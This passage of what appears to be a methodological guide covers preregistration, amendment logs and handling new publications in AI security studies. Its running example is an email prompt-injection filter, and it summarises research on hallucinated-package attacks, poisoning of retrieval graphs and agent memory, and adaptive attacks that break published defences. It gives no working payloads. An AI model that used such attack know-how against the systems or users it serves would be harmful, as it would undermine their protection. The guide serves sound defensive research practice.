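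If the team changes its analysis after learning the main result, the paper should keep the registered analysis as the main one and report the new one beside it, even if the new one is clearly better. A plain error, such as a program that counts some successes twice, is a partial exception, because nobody would defend the uncorrected number. The team should still print both figures, and ideally ask someone who doesn't know the result to check the correction, because people usually search less hard for errors when the result already suits them.

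### Twenty changes to a study of invented packages

A study can be in different states for different claims, as *The Range Shrinks, the Threat Remains* (Churilov, 2026) shows. Language models that write code sometimes tell programmers to install packages that don't exist. An attacker can register such a name and fill the package with malware. Churilov collected 199,840 answers to coding questions from five models in April 2026 and published how often each model invented a package. The November version then rechecked every name, this time against the live registries for Python and JavaScript packages.

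It also included a new question. A list of names that all five models had invented had been accidentally public for six months, and Churilov wanted to know whether people had registered those names more often than comparable unpublished ones.

Churilov committed a plan on 7 November, before the first live check, and never edited it. A separate log records 20 later entries.

| When Churilov wrote the entry | Number | Examples | What Churilov could know |
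|---|---|---|---|
| Before the first live check | 13 | Stop counting correct import statements as invented packages | Earlier estimates of how often models invent packages; nothing about later registrations |
| After the first live check, before any group result | 6 | How to treat placeholders and removed malware | Possibly the registries' answers for single names |
| After the analysis | 1 | Inspect one newly registered package | The main results |

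The thirteen early entries belong to the second state for the new question, because each name was already either registered or unregistered but Churilov hadn't looked. The six later entries are close to the boundary with the third. Registry answers for individual names may have shown him that some packages were empty placeholders and needed a category, without showing which group had more registrations.

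In the main comparison, outsiders had registered none of the 87 published names and 2 of the 101 unpublished ones. With so few registrations, a rule that moved one or two names couldn't have changed the verdict. Under Churilov's pre-registered test, outsiders would have had to register eight of the published names for the difference to be significant.

For the rates of invented packages, the same thirteen entries came much later in the process, when Churilov already had the answers and had published rates for them. One early entry concerned import statements, the lines in which a program loads a package. Some packages have one name for installing and another for importing. For example, programmers install opencv-python but import it as cv2. Earlier versions of the study had counted import names like cv2 as inventions. Removing them could only lower the rates, as anyone familiar with the old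 data could have predicted.

The change was still right, because the code in question was correct. Churilov also made its effect easy to check by breaking down each correction. For the model Claude Haiku 4.5, the number of invented mentions fell from 1,394 to 1,098. Of the 296 removed, 189 were import names, 51 belonged to packages that already existed when the model named them, 44 were names that no registry would accept, and 12 were removed for other reasons. A reader who rejects the import rule can add the 189 back. Authors should provide this kind of breakdown for every change that affects a published number.

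The last entry recorded a safety measure. One of the published names had since become a real package, so Churilov downloaded its archive and listed the contents without running anything. The archive contained no code. The check helped describe the package but couldn't change the count.

The log has two weaknesses. Its dates come from a local repository, as Churilov acknowledges, so readers have to trust the author that the entries divide into 13, 6 and 1. The thirteen early entries also came within a day or so of the plan, which suggests that Churilov froze the plan before trying it out. Testing it on a few invented names would probably have exposed several of the gaps.

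### Sixteen amendments without a record of what the author had seen

The table of amendments in He's thesis gives the date, subject and hypothesis of each. Only two of the 16 entries indicate how far the experiments had got when the change was made. One covers the number of false passages for a comparison, which was fixed "before any paired-set run". The other covers three test cases, which were chosen before He had generated any poisoned text for them. For the other 14, readers have to compare the amendment's date with the dates of the experiments.

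Three amendments to one registered plan show why the timing of changes matters. The plan predicted that attacks on the system's graph, a network of facts that the software extracts from its documents, would succeed more often than attacks on the text. It left the statistical test for later, and the researcher fixed it on 7 October, three days after registration, along with the number of false passages per question. If he already had the results of the text attack, he knew half of the comparison when he set the terms for the other half. The table doesn't show whether he had them. A biased choice is unlikely, however, because the outcome was the opposite of the prediction, with the graph attack succeeding on 22 of 150 questions and the text attack on 33.

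The twelfth and thirteenth amendments, dated 21 October, are harder to judge. They concern the third layer of the defence, which withholds any answer it can't confirm against the cited documents. On 18 October, He had run the registered comparison of all eight combinations of layers. A rule about when to withhold answers directly affects the attack success rate, because a withheld answer counts as a failed attack, and configurations with this layer refused 69% to 80% of poisoned questions. Readers could decide whether the change was blind if the table had a column listing what He had read by 21 October.

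An amendment can also make the statistical tests stricter. The 7 October amendment added two hypotheses to the confirmatory group, raising the total from five to seven. The analysis used Holm's correction, which compares the smallest p-value with 5% divided by the number of tests, the next smallest with 5% divided by one fewer, and so on. The first threshold therefore fell from 1% to 0.71%. This made each of the original five hypotheses harder to confirm, so authors need to list the group's hypotheses again whenever the group changes.

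In a later batch of experiments, He replaced a criterion after a small trial. The plan had required a second language model, used to grade answers, to give identical replies when it graded the same answer twice. In a trial on two answers, one reply differed by a single synonym, although the score was the same. He then required at least 90% agreement on the verdicts when the model graded 60 answers twice, and the verdicts agreed for all 58 usable answers. He calls the new criterion stricter, which is true of the number of answers it covers but not of the agreement it requires. It is more sensible, because a synonym in the explanation has no effect on the results. He made the change before the full run, so the perfect agreement counts as the result of a real test.

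### Changing the claim instead of the analysis

Authors can follow every step of a plan and still deviate from it by claiming more than they tested. Suppose the email team registers the question of whether its filter protects one assistant, gets a good result, and concludes that filters of this kind protect assistants in general. A log that covers only methods wouldn't record this change, because the analysis is the same. The team may have good reasons for the broader claim, but the paper should answer the registered question first and say that the broader claim goes beyond it.

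Small changes of wording can have the same effect. *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?* (Alotaibi and Ahmed, 2026) studied whether several defences around a language model fail together. "Fail together" can refer to three different quantities: how often the same harmful requests get past two defences when the attacker writes a new prompt for each, how often a single prompt gets past both, and how often an attack on the whole stack succeeds. The first two can differ because, for example, a fluent prompt that gets past a filter for odd-looking text may well fail against a second defence that judges meaning.

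An earlier version of the study measured the first quantity but described defences that "fail on the same inputs", which is the second. The new version reports all three and matches each claim to the quantity that supports it. The choice of quantity affects the results. Combining measurements of the separate defences gave an estimate that the stack would wrongly refuse 60% of harmless requests, but the assembled stack refused 83%. A team that registers one of these quantities and reports another should log the change like any other, even if it ran the same code.

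### When a deviation makes a test stronger

Not every deviation weakens a study. In *When and How to Deviate From a Preregistration*, Lakens (2024) distinguishes a deviation's effect on the severity of the test from its effect on the validity of the conclusion. Severity is the test's capacity to expose a false claim, and validity depends on whether the test measures what the researchers say it measures. A deviation can raise or lower severity, and it can improve validity in either case.

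Lakens lists five occasions for deviating. The table applies them to the email filter.

| Occasion | Example | Effect on the test |
|---|---|---|
| Unforeseen event | The mail host starts deleting messages at the attacker's test address, so the team counts forwarded emails from the assistant's own log | More valid, because deleted messages no longer look like failed attacks |
| Error in the plan | The attached code stops the attacker after 5 attempts instead of 25 | More severe after correction |
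| Missing information | No rule covers an email that the assistant forwards only in part | Less severe if the team chooses a rule after seeing which one helps the filter |
| Violated assumption | The 200 cases turn out to share 60 templates, so the team resamples templates instead of cases | More valid, usually with a wider interval |
| Failed background assumption | The assistant cuts off long emails before reaching the hidden command | More valid if the team replaces all such cases; less severe if it picks which ones to replace |

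The second row shows how large the gain in severity can be. Suppose an attacker with 25 attempts can break a poor filter in 30% of cases. If each attempt has the same independent chance of success, an attacker who stops after five will break it in only about 7%. A claim of "fewer than one case in ten" would probably pass the faulty test and almost certainly fail the corrected one. Even if the team found the bug after seeing the results, readers would have less reason to suspect the fix, because it makes the team's own claim harder to pass.

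Whether a repair favours the authors depends on what they want to show. A repair that allows extra attempts helps researchers who are promoting a new attack. The log entry should therefore state which result the authors were hoping for.

A late change can also be sound when the data confirm the reason for it. In *Preregistration has a socio-epistemological and a logical rationale*, Mayo mentions the 1919 eclipse expeditions, which tested Einstein's prediction that the sun bends starlight. One set of photographs was blurred, and astronomers used the same data to find the cause and to test that explanation. Similarly, a security team might find 30 strange results, open the logs and see that the filter had crashed during exactly those runs. The results prompted the search, but the crash would appear in the logs whatever the team hoped for. An explanation with no such record, like "the model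 seemed unstable that day", deserves much less trust.

### A table for readers

Logs grow long, and readers of a paper need a shorter account. Willroth and Atherton (2024), in *Best Laid Plans*, offer a standard table for this, which they designed after using several improvised formats in their own papers. Each deviation gets one row. Researchers choose its type, reason and timing from fixed lists, quote the original wording, describe what they did instead, and explain how the change might affect a reader's interpretation. The listed reasons include typing errors, new knowledge, a reviewer's request and a misunderstanding among co-authors.

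The five timing options match the four states above, except that they separate changes made before data collection from changes made during it. During data collection, a team testing agents or language models may have seen anything from no results to a running score, so the entry should still include what the team had seen. A security team would also need types of change that psychologists don't use, such as changes to the attacker, the model version and the judge.

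A second part of the table lists unregistered steps, which are choices the authors had to make because the plan didn't cover them. If the email plan had no rule for partly forwarded emails, counting them as successes wouldn't contradict the plan, but the team would have had as much freedom as if it had changed a rule. Many of these gaps come from vague plans, and listing them removes the advantage of being vague.

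There is limited but encouraging evidence for authors who fear that a long table of deviations will hurt their paper's chances. Willroth and Atherton asked journal editors to rate how deviations affect their view of a paper, from 1 (very negative) to 5 (very positive). Deviations that the authors had reported and explained averaged 3.3, while those that came to light only in peer review averaged 1.3. The final sample contained 34 of the 170 psychology editors approached, and those who answered registered most of their own studies, so they probably view the practice more favorably than editors elsewhere. No comparable survey of reviewers at security conferences appears to exist.

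The guide also advises authors to leave the registration unchanged once the results are known and to report any deviation in the paper. Otherwise, a reader who opens only the latest version of the plan will find that it matches the results and miss the deviation. For corrections made before the data come in, some registries let authors file a dated update.

### Registering in stages

If changes are this common, a team could plan for them. In *Multi-Stage Registration*, Goos proposes dividing a study into stages, such as data collection, cleaning, hypothesis testing and exploration. The researcher registers the whole project at the start but may leave parts open. After each stage, they record any deviations in a public logbook, revise the plan for the remaining stages, and register it again before continuing.

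Goos gives the example of a hypothetical researcher who plans to study 100 people, ends up with 140, and then removes four for invalid answers. If the researcher documents both changes before running the main test, that test can remain confirmatory. A comparison that the researcher adds after seeing its result is exploratory.

This suits security work well. The email team could first register the attacker, cases and success rule. After the runs, one member could check for crashes and missing files without seeing outcomes. The team would then register the final exclusions and the analysis code before decrypting the outcomes. It wouldn't have to guess in March how the software might fail, and it would still commit to its analysis before learning the result.

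Goos's rule for what stays confirmatory is that the information available before the final registration must not be enough to predict the outcome reliably. Taken literally, this is too strict, because a team that has tested its filter thoroughly on development cases can often predict the result on new ones, and that prediction is what it wants to test. The danger comes from information in the test data, so the rule works better if it covers only that. The team might ask whether a colleague who had seen as much of the test data as the team has, and knew nothing else about the project, could guess the result.

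Goos recommends Git for the logbook and calls its updates permanent, but authors can rewrite Git history, so each stage needs its own outside timestamp. Goos admits that there is little or no evidence that registration in stages works. A team can also look at the data between stages, so a careless one could have more opportunities to adjust its plan than under a single registration.

### If changes are allowed, is the error rate still known?

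In *Preregistration does not improve the transparent evaluation of severity in Popper's philosophy*, Rubin (2025) raises the more basic objection that allowing sensible changes to a plan leaves the error rate unknown, even if researchers report every change honestly.

In this argument, the 5% error rate is a property of a procedure that researchers repeat on many samples. Suppose a researcher registers Student's t-test, which compares two averages and assumes that both groups vary equally. In one sample they don't, so the researcher switches to Welch's t-test, which drops the assumption. Over many repetitions, this researcher would use two tests. Unexpected features of other samples would lead to other tests, and nobody can know in advance how many. The formula for repeated tests, 1 − 0.95ᵏ, then can't be used to calculate the error rate, because k, the number of tests, is unknown.

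This applies even to a study that followed its plan exactly, because the researcher would have deviated if the sample had looked different. Rubin concludes that readers can judge the error rate no better with an adjustable plan than with no plan. Forbidding all changes would restore the rate, but it would force researchers to use the wrong test in some samples. They could instead limit their conclusion to the sample and test they used, as the statistician R. A. Fisher recommended, and give up the claim about repetitions. Rubin accepts that registration helps when testers know their process well enough to follow a fixed procedure, as in industrial quality control.

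Lakens and Mayo both defend registration because it helps readers judge severity, but neither is replying to this objection, and Lakens wrote before Rubin. According to Rubin, Lakens wants peers to consider which other analyses the authors could have defended and whether those would give the same result. Rubin answers that this overlooks the analyses that other samples would have required.

Mayo's article appeared a year after Rubin's and doesn't discuss it, although Rubin thanks Mayo for comments on a draft and notes that she doesn't agree with all of it. For Mayo, the main fault of searching through data is that the researcher has done a poor job of telling a real effect from a spurious one in the case at hand, not the long-run error rate. On this view, readers should ask how the particular change affected the test, and a good log lets them do that.

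Rubin's formula seems to overstate the problem for honest changes. It gives the chance of at least one false positive when a researcher runs all k tests and counts any success. Someone who switches tests runs only one of them for the verdict. Suppose that the filter does nothing, and that in 30% of repetitions a fault in the mail server makes the team use test B instead of test A. Each has a 5% error rate, and the fault has nothing to do with the outcomes. The overall rate is then

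0.7 × 5% + 0.3 × 5% = 5%

It would stay at 5% with a hundred possible tests, as long as the reason for choosing one never depended on the result and each was valid where the team used it. But suppose the team switches to test B only when test A finds nothing. If the tests are independent, the rate becomes

5% + 95% × 5% = 9.75%

which is exactly what Rubin's formula gives for k = 2. The number of possible changes therefore matters less than whether the result could have influenced the choice.

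Real cases often fall between these two. A researcher who examines how much the groups vary has looked at the outcomes, but only at their spread. When the choice is between Student's and Welch's tests, the effect of having looked is usually small, because with groups of equal size the tests calculate the same statistic and differ only slightly in the threshold. When a researcher changes the judge after reading 20 transcripts, nobody can say how large the effect is. Rubin is right about such cases, and a log can show which changes have this problem but can't measure the effect.

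The team can do better by registering the rules for amendments along with the plan. The email team might allow changes to the main analysis only until its colleague releases the key to the outcomes, and require that any decision to make a change be based on logs without condition labels. After that, the team runs the registered code once and reports its output as the main result, whatever else it reports beside it. Later deviations then can't affect the error rate of the main test, because they never replace that test.

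The drawback is that the team may have to publish a main result it no longer believes, as when Moutesidis's frozen code returned "incomplete pairs" for a study with eight usable targets. Publishing that result alongside the corrected analysis, and explaining why the two differ, is awkward, but it lets readers choose between them.

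## When a new publication appears during the project

Research on attacks against language models moves so fast that a plan can go out of date before the team finishes its test. Suppose the email team registers its plan on 1 March, and on 3 March another group publishes a better way to get past filters. If the team ignores the paper, readers will call its test obsolete, but if it changes the plan, it will look as if it wanted an excuse to do so. The right choice depends on which part of the plan the paper affects and what the team already knows about its own results.

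### What a publication can change

*When and How to Deviate From a Preregistration* lists occasions for deviating from a plan, including the discovery of an error in the plan or a false background assumption. A new paper usually reveals one of these two. For a security test, it helps to be more specific and ask whether the new paper affects the attacker, the defence, the measuring instrument or the claim to be first.

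The best-known example of a stronger attack is *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, October 2025), which tuned general search methods against 12 published defences. The tuned attacks got past most of the defences more than 90% of the time, although the developers of most had reported attack success rates near zero. Against the two defences that only mark or repeat the user's instructions, as few as 1% of a standard set of attacks succeeded, compared with more than 95% of the tuned ones. If a team had registered a test with standard attacks that September, the test would still have been valid for those attacks, but few readers would have taken it as evidence about a determined attacker.

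A paper can also break a defence that the team relies on. In May 2025, Jia and colleagues retested StruQ and SecAlign, two methods that train a model to ignore injected commands. Models trained with either method lost much of their general ability and were still vulnerable even to known attacks. The methods' developers had often tested them with a single injected command to print a fixed phrase. If the email team had planned to compare its filter with SecAlign as the strongest rival, it could still run the comparison, but beating SecAlign would be weaker evidence that the filter is good. If the paper had broken the team's own filter, the team would have to ask whether its research question was still open.

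Benchmarks and judges can also turn out to be faulty. In February 2026, OpenAI advised developers to switch from the SWE-bench Verified coding tasks to SWE-bench Pro in *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities*. On 8 July it withdrew that advice in *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, after auditing the 731 public tasks in SWE-bench Pro. An automated filter flagged 286 tasks for review. AI agents working with a researcher then judged 200 to be broken, while experienced engineers judged 249 to be. OpenAI estimates that about 30% of the tasks are broken overall. Some tests rejected correct solutions, and others accepted incomplete ones. These tasks measure coding, not security, but a team that had followed the February advice and registered a study in the spring would have had to decide what to do with its plan.

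Dropping the broken tasks can bias the results. OpenAI's filter was based on models' attempts and how they failed, so it was probably more likely to flag tasks that models found hard. Removing the flagged tasks could therefore raise every model's score. A team in this position should report its results both on all the tasks and on those that passed the audit.

Sometimes another group publishes the same result first. *Merge-Based Vocabulary Extension Stalls at the Pre-Tokenizer* (Chaudhary, 2026) reports a case from outside security. On 4 October 2026, Chaudhary registered a study of how language models process Nepali, then found that other researchers had published the answers five weeks earlier. An earlier publication like this affects only what researchers can claim as new, and the registered test remains as sound as before.

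### Why outside information can leave the error rate alone

The email team's error rate stayed at 5% when a mail-server fault, not the results, determined which test it used. A new publication can also lead a team to change its test without raising the error rate.

Suppose outside information leads the team to plan i with probability pᵢ, and plan i has an error rate αᵢ of at most α. Then

overall error rate = p₁α₁ + p₂α₂ + … ≤ (p₁ + p₂ + …) × α = α

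because the probabilities add up to 1. For example, if there is a 30% chance that a paper moves the team from a test with a 5% error rate to a more cautious one with 4%, the overall rate is 4.7%.

The calculation assumes that the information behind the team's choice of plan is independent of the chance variation in the team's own data. Strictly, αᵢ is the error rate of plan i in the cases where the team chooses it, and under this assumption it is no higher than the plan's ordinary error rate. The paper may still give the team a lot of evidence about whether filters work, and so help it predict the result. But a paper about an attack on a different filter with different emails can't contain information about the chance variation in the team's own sample of emails and replies.

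The argument also covers only the error rate. If the team replaces a strong attacker with a weak one, the error rate is still 5% for the claim that its filter stops weak attacks, but unknown for the claim that it stops current attacks, because the team never tested that.

*Patching the Protocol* (2026) classifies repairs to registered plans in experiments with language models. It separates repairs made before data collection from later ones and records each repair's effect on data already collected. When a publication prompts a change to the plan, the amendment log should also give the date the publication became public, which anyone can check, and the date the team first read it, for which readers have to take the team's word.

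### How the argument fails

The most common danger is that the team has already seen results when it decides whether to act on a paper. If it follows the paper only after a disappointing result, it gets a second chance of a false positive, as it would by switching tests for that reason. This happens even though the paper's publication is unrelated to the team's data, because the decision to follow it depends on that data. Even if a recent paper offered a respectable reason to use a different judge in only 40% of projects, the false-positive rate would rise from 5% to 6.9%, assuming the two judges' errors are independent.

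Papers can also supply a ready explanation for an awkward result. *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?* (2026), a study of references that language models invent, describes a similar temptation. The registered plan said how to interpret a difference in two of the three possible directions, but early evidence then made the third the most likely. The researchers rejected one version of the missing rule because it would have let every possible result support their claim. A team that amends its plan after reading a paper can likewise ask which result would still count against its own claim.

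When many papers appear, the team can also choose which ones to follow. If it chooses without knowing anything about its own results, and each possible plan is a sound test of the claim, the error rate still can't exceed 5%. But the team can easily choose papers that suit it. Suppose ten relevant papers appear in a month. Six describe stronger attacks, and four argue that common judges count too many successes. If the team adopts a stricter judge and ignores the attacks, it will report lower attack success rates and may claim that its filter withstands current attacks without having tested the filter against them.

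If the team already knows its results, each additional paper gives it another chance to get a favourable result. With the registered analysis and five papers to choose from, it has six tests. If these are independent, the formula for repeated tests gives a 26% chance of at least one false positive. The team should therefore log every relevant paper it considers, including those that changed nothing, with a reason for each decision.

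The argument also fails if the new paper reports results for the same model on the same test items. Suppose the email team plans to run a public collection of 300 emails through a public model at temperature zero. Before the team starts, another group publishes the model's reply to each of those emails, scored by three judges. The model will give the team almost the same replies, so the team has in effect already seen its data, even if its timestamp is earlier than its first run. It can look up which judge will make its filter look best.

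A higher temperature only partly solves this. The replies will vary, but an email that got past the filter for the other group will probably do so again. The team's 95% interval treats the 300 emails as a random sample of what an attacker might write, and the paper reports results for that same sample. A paper on the same model with different emails does not cause this problem, so the simplest remedy is to write new emails. If the team can't, it should treat the published results as its own partial results and label any change they might have influenced as made after seeing them.

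### A stronger attack and 300 attempts per arm

A simpler version of the email test shows how much the timing matters. The team tries each of 300 stock emails once with the filter off and once with it on. Suppose the attacks succeed 40% of the time with the filter off and 15% with it on. The measured reduction will be about 25 percentage points, with a 95% interval from 18 to 32. Under the registered rule, the filter counts as useful if the whole interval lies above 10 points, so it passes.

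Then someone publishes an attack that would succeed 70% of the time with the filter off and 55% with it on, though the team doesn't know these rates. A test with this attack would show a reduction of about 15 points, with an interval from 7 to 23, so the verdict would be "inconclusive".

If the paper appears before any run, the team can replace the stock emails with the new attack and timestamp the amendment. A better option is to keep the two original arms and add two more for the new attack, one with the filter off and one with it on. That raises the number of attempts from 600 to 1,200, which adds $6 at a cent per attempt.

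With four arms, the team needs a rule for combining the two comparisons. If a pass against either attack is enough to call the filter useful, the team has two chances of a false positive and should use a threshold of 2.5% for each. If the filter must pass against both, the team can keep 5% for each. If the combined claim is false, the filter doesn't help enough against at least one attack, and the test for that attack will wrongly pass it at most 5% of the time. For a defence, requiring both usually makes more sense, because a real attacker will use whichever attack works.

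Suppose the paper appears after the team has run 150 attempts in each arm but before it has scored any. If nobody has seen the outcomes or anything that reveals them, the team can still amend the plan. But it shouldn't switch attacks halfway and pool the results. The success rates would average 55% with the filter off and 35% with it on, and the 20-point reduction would not be the filter's effect on either attack.

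Switching to the new attack can distort the results more if the team runs one arm after the other. Suppose it had finished all 300 attempts with the filter off, using stock attacks, and then used the new attack with the filter on. The success rate would be 40% in the first arm and 55% in the second, and the team would conclude that the filter helps attackers. The team should alternate between the arms from the start and make any change in both at the same point.

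*The Model Proposes, the Code Disposes* (2026), a study of an AI agent that looks for security flaws, added the same sentence to both arms' prompts from run 12 onward, banning a risky kind of test. It then compared the arms separately before and after the change. The median on the main measure rose from 2 to 5 in the arm with the full system and stayed at 0 in the other. The full system had the higher median in both periods, but a single pooled figure would have hidden that the difference changed in size.

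The email team's best choice at the halfway point is to finish the original 300 attempts per arm and add 300 per arm with the new attack, registering the addition before anyone decrypts the outcomes. If it can run only 600 attempts in total, it can stop the stock attacks at 150 per arm and use the rest for the new attack. The intervals would then run from about 15 to 35 points for the stock attacks and from about 4 to 26 for the new one. The filter would still pass against the stock attacks, but the verdict on the new attack would remain inconclusive.

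If the new paper appears after scoring, the main result is still 120 successful attacks out of 300 with the filter off and 45 out of 300 with it on. The team's own paper should say that this result applies to stock attacks. To test the new attack, the team should register another study with new emails, because the scored emails have shown the team which wordings get through. Adding a harder test after a good result gives readers little cause for suspicion, but they should be much more suspicious if the filter failed against stock attacks and the team then found a paper describing an attack that the filter stops.

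### Amending, adding an arm, starting again or stopping

| Option | When it fits | What it costs |
|---|---|---|
| Amend the plan | Nobody has seen outcomes, and the old question has lost its point | The original test |
| Keep the original and add a registered arm | Nobody has seen outcomes, and the old question still matters | More attempts, and a rule for combining the results |
| Register a new study | The team has seen outcomes | New test cases and more time |
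| Stop | The paper has answered the question, or shown that the measure can't answer it | The work already done |

Adding an arm is usually the best of these for tests of language models, because extra attempts are easy to run and readers get both results. It doesn't help if the benchmark or judge is badly broken, since more attempts would repeat the same errors. Stopping is the easiest option to abuse, because a team that suspects its results are poor can use someone else's paper as an excuse to abandon them. A team that stops should therefore make that decision while the outcomes are still encrypted, or publish the outcomes it has seen.

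Clinical researchers face the same choices, with patients at risk. ICH E9, the international guidance on trial statistics adopted in 1998, accepts that medical knowledge gained outside a long trial may justify changing which patients can join. Under the guidance, researchers should make such a change without finding out who received which treatment, and record it in an amendment.

Large trials usually have an independent monitoring committee that can see the results while the trial's leaders can't. If the committee suggests a new main measure after reading a paper, nobody can tell whether the paper or the results prompted the suggestion. So the leaders usually decide on changes to the design, and the committee advises on whether the trial can safely continue.

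Outside evidence can stop a trial within hours. The American trial ADAPT was testing whether the painkillers celecoxib or naproxen could prevent Alzheimer's disease. On 17 December 2004, another trial halted celecoxib because patients taking it had more heart attacks and strokes. ADAPT suspended its treatments the same day, although its own data had not shown the same increase for celecoxib. The investigators still published the data they had collected.

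Some trials are designed to add treatments as knowledge changes. Researchers running RECOVERY, a British trial of Covid-19 treatments that began in March 2020, added new arms under one continuing protocol. They compared patients on each treatment with others who joined during the same period, because the disease and its usual care were changing. The email team should likewise run new attempts with the filter off alongside any arm it adds, since the provider may have changed the model in the meantime. The team can also discard a half-finished test and start again for a few dollars, which isn't possible in a trial because the same patients can't be recruited twice.

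### Writing the search into the plan

A search before registration prevents some of these problems. *From Runnable to Verifiable* (2026), a reproducibility study of how researchers use language models to confirm software flaws, is a useful example. The researchers fixed their search protocol in a file. The search returned 815 records, and 552 remained after they applied the date limits and removed duplicates. Five exclusion rules then cut the list to 104 papers, which they froze on 8 August 2026. They also report how many papers each rule removed, such as 249 that did not involve a real vulnerability.

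That study needed a thorough search because published papers were its subject. The email team could fit what it needs on one page of its plan:

| Entry | Email team's text |
|---|---|
| First search | 24 February, in two named databases and one preprint server; search terms and full results attached |
| Cut-off | A paper made public after 24 February changes the registered test only if it meets a trigger below |
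| Stronger attack | Trigger: with the filter off, a published attack breaks at least 20 points more of the development cases than the planned one. Response: add two arms. |
| Broken defence | Trigger: a published attack gets past this filter or a close copy. Response: add two arms with that attack. |
| Faulty judge | Trigger: a published fault changes more than 5 of the judge's verdicts on 100 hand-labelled development replies. Response: correct the judge and report both versions. |
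| Same question | Trigger: a paper tests the same kind of filter against an attacker who knows its rules. Response: keep the test and withdraw any claim to be first. |
| Who decides | A colleague who cannot see outcomes or provider bills |
| Last date for changes | When the colleague releases the key to the outcomes |
| Second search | In the week before submission, with the same terms; list every relevant paper |

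The thresholds of 20 points and 5 verdicts are arbitrary, but the team fixes them beforehand and a colleague can apply them with little judgement, so the team can't heed only the papers it likes. The team runs tests on development cases because an attack that did well on another group's model may do badly on this one. The tests also show whether the team can get a published attack to work before it spends money on new arms.

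Someone should also check why a trigger's condition was met. In *Injection-Execution Dissociation* (2026), a study of attacks that plant instructions in an AI agent's stored memory, the plan required replacing any model on which attacks succeeded less than 10% of the time in one condition. The success rates on the two models were 0% and 0.9%, because a bug had put arguments in the wrong order. After the researchers fixed it, the attacks succeeded every time on both models. Following the rule automatically would have discarded two suitable models and left the bug in place.

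Researchers use the second search, which comes too late to change the test, to correct the paper's claims, especially any claim to be first, and to tell readers about attacks that appeared after the runs.

### When someone else publishes first

Chaudhary's study is about tokens, the pieces a language model divides text into. Many models split Nepali words at every vowel sign because their rules don't count those signs as letters. These models use 2.6 to 5.8 times as many tokens for Nepali as for the same text in English.

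At 17:59 on 4 October 2026, Chaudhary registered hypotheses about the cause of this, along with experiments on several scripts and on models trained from scratch. The literature check then turned up a paper by Regmi and colleagues that had already covered all of it. Chaudhary withdrew the hypotheses as contributions and registered a new plan at 18:16, before training any model. The new plan was to test whether developers could repair the splitting rule in an existing model without changing how it divides English.

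Regmi and colleagues had found that a better splitting rule improved predictions of Nepali text by 4.4% in models trained from scratch. Chaudhary instead added the repaired rule and new Nepali tokens to two existing models and trained them further on a fixed amount of text. These models predicted Nepali less well than models with new tokens and the old rule. Models that kept their original tokens did best, so the main hypothesis failed.

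One of the four predictions in the new plan concerned something Chaudhary had already measured, so Chaudhary's paper reports it as a measurement. All the times come from a repository that Chaudhary controls, so there is no outside evidence that the new plan came before training. Seventeen minutes is also very little time to find a paper, understand it and design another study. Chaudhary used a language model to search the literature and draft text, which may explain the speed, or some of the new design may have existed already. Either way, a search before the first registration could have found the other paper.

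A team that has already started its runs can keep its question, remove the word "first" from the title and abstract, and present the study as a replication. If the timestamp on its plan is earlier than the other paper, readers can also see that the team did not copy the design. If the published effect was a fluke, a second independent test has only a one in twenty chance of finding it. The replication may even be the better evidence, because researchers are more likely to publish striking results than dull ones, and a public plan makes it harder for the team to hide a failure.

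Few studies are exact duplicates, and researchers should describe the differences specifically enough for a reader to check. *Trusting the Tool* (2026) tests how language models that look for flaws in code respond to findings from other software. The researchers name concurrent studies as the closest to theirs and list three differences. One is that they pair each false finding with a true one about the same operation in the code, which separates the effect of a false finding from the effect of receiving any finding.

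Careful wording can also keep a claim of novelty true if an earlier study turns up. Dhuri (2026), in *Markdown Is Not a Firewall*, tested whether a file of written rules keeps coding agents within security boundaries, and describes the study as the first pre-registered test of its kind "as far as I could find". A dated record of the search would also show readers how hard the author had looked.

Some conferences set how old a paper must be before reviewers can hold it against a submission. NeurIPS 2025 generally treated papers that appeared online after 1 March, about eleven weeks before the submission deadline, as contemporaneous. Reviewers were not supposed to reject a submission because of a comparison with such a paper, but authors still had to cite and discuss it. ICLR, another large machine-learning conference, has used a window of about four months and has counted only publication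 at a peer-reviewed venue, so authors could be excused for missing a preprint. The main conferences on language processing have used three months. The large security conferences, such as IEEE Security and Privacy and USENIX Security, seem to have no comparable fixed window and to leave more to reviewers. Conferences revise these rules often, so authors should check the current call for papers.

Under an exception in the NeurIPS rule, any paper that influenced a submission counted as prior work, however recent it was. If the email team records in its log that it added two arms because of a paper published on 3 March, it can't ask reviewers to treat that paper as contemporaneous.

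### Why there are few cases so far

No AI security study appears to have reported amending its registered plan because of a new publication. The reasons researchers give for changes are mostly practical. Dhuri changed the list of agents when free services closed or software proved incompatible, and one agent's runs ended early when its prepaid credit ran out. A script error also prevented the runs needed for three hypotheses. *Signed but Not Safe* (2026), a study of how AI agents pass requirements to one another, limited its confirmatory analysis to one model because of scheduling. The later changes that Churilov describes concern package names and the registries that list them.

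The closest case comes from alignment research, which studies whether AI systems act as people intend. *Principled Under Pressure* (2026) tests whether language models act against their own stated moral judgements when a scenario gives them an incentive to do so. After a literature search, the author made two amendments on 13 September 2026, before any model had produced data. One restated what was new about the study, and the other recorded a rival prediction, based on a paper by Huang and colleagues, that the models might hardly differ from one another.

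Neither amendment appears to have changed the test, so neither could have raised its error rate. Recording the rival prediction still made the result more informative, because the five models differed. Two acted against their own judgement more often when the incentive was present, two showed no such effect, and the fifth gave an unclear result. The author suggests that Huang and colleagues had measured something else. The email team could also record a rival prediction whenever a paper predicts a different result from the team's own but gives no reason to change the method.

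Small studies may also finish before a relevant paper is likely to appear. Dhuri began the counted runs the day after publishing the final plan and finished them in under 14 hours. Most of Chaudhary's work took about 11 hours. Both Regmi's and Huang's papers were already public when the researchers amended their plans. For studies this short, the search before registration matters more than the triggers. A team that spends three months recruiting human attackers is much more likely to need both.

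Some researchers may also have changed their plans after reading a paper and recorded a different reason, or none. If the amendment log has no place to list the papers the team read, readers can't rule this out.

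## Reporting plans and design decisions that were dropped

A paper can look complete even when its authors have dropped part of the plan. Suppose the email team meant to test its filter on 100 English and 100 French emails. The filter lowers the attack success rate by 30 percentage points on the English emails but by only 4 on the French ones, so the average reduction is 17 points. If the team leaves out the French results, it reports a reduction of 30 points, and readers can't tell that the plan included French emails.

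The team might instead have dropped French before running anything, because none of its members could check French replies. The claim would then be narrower, but 30 points would be a fair result for English. To tell these cases apart, readers need to know which part of its plan the team dropped, when and why, whether any data existed by then, and who had seen them. They also need to know what the paper can no longer claim.

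### From early drafts to runs that never happened

How much a team should report depends on how far the dropped idea had got.

| Type | Example from the email study | What to report |
|---|---|---|
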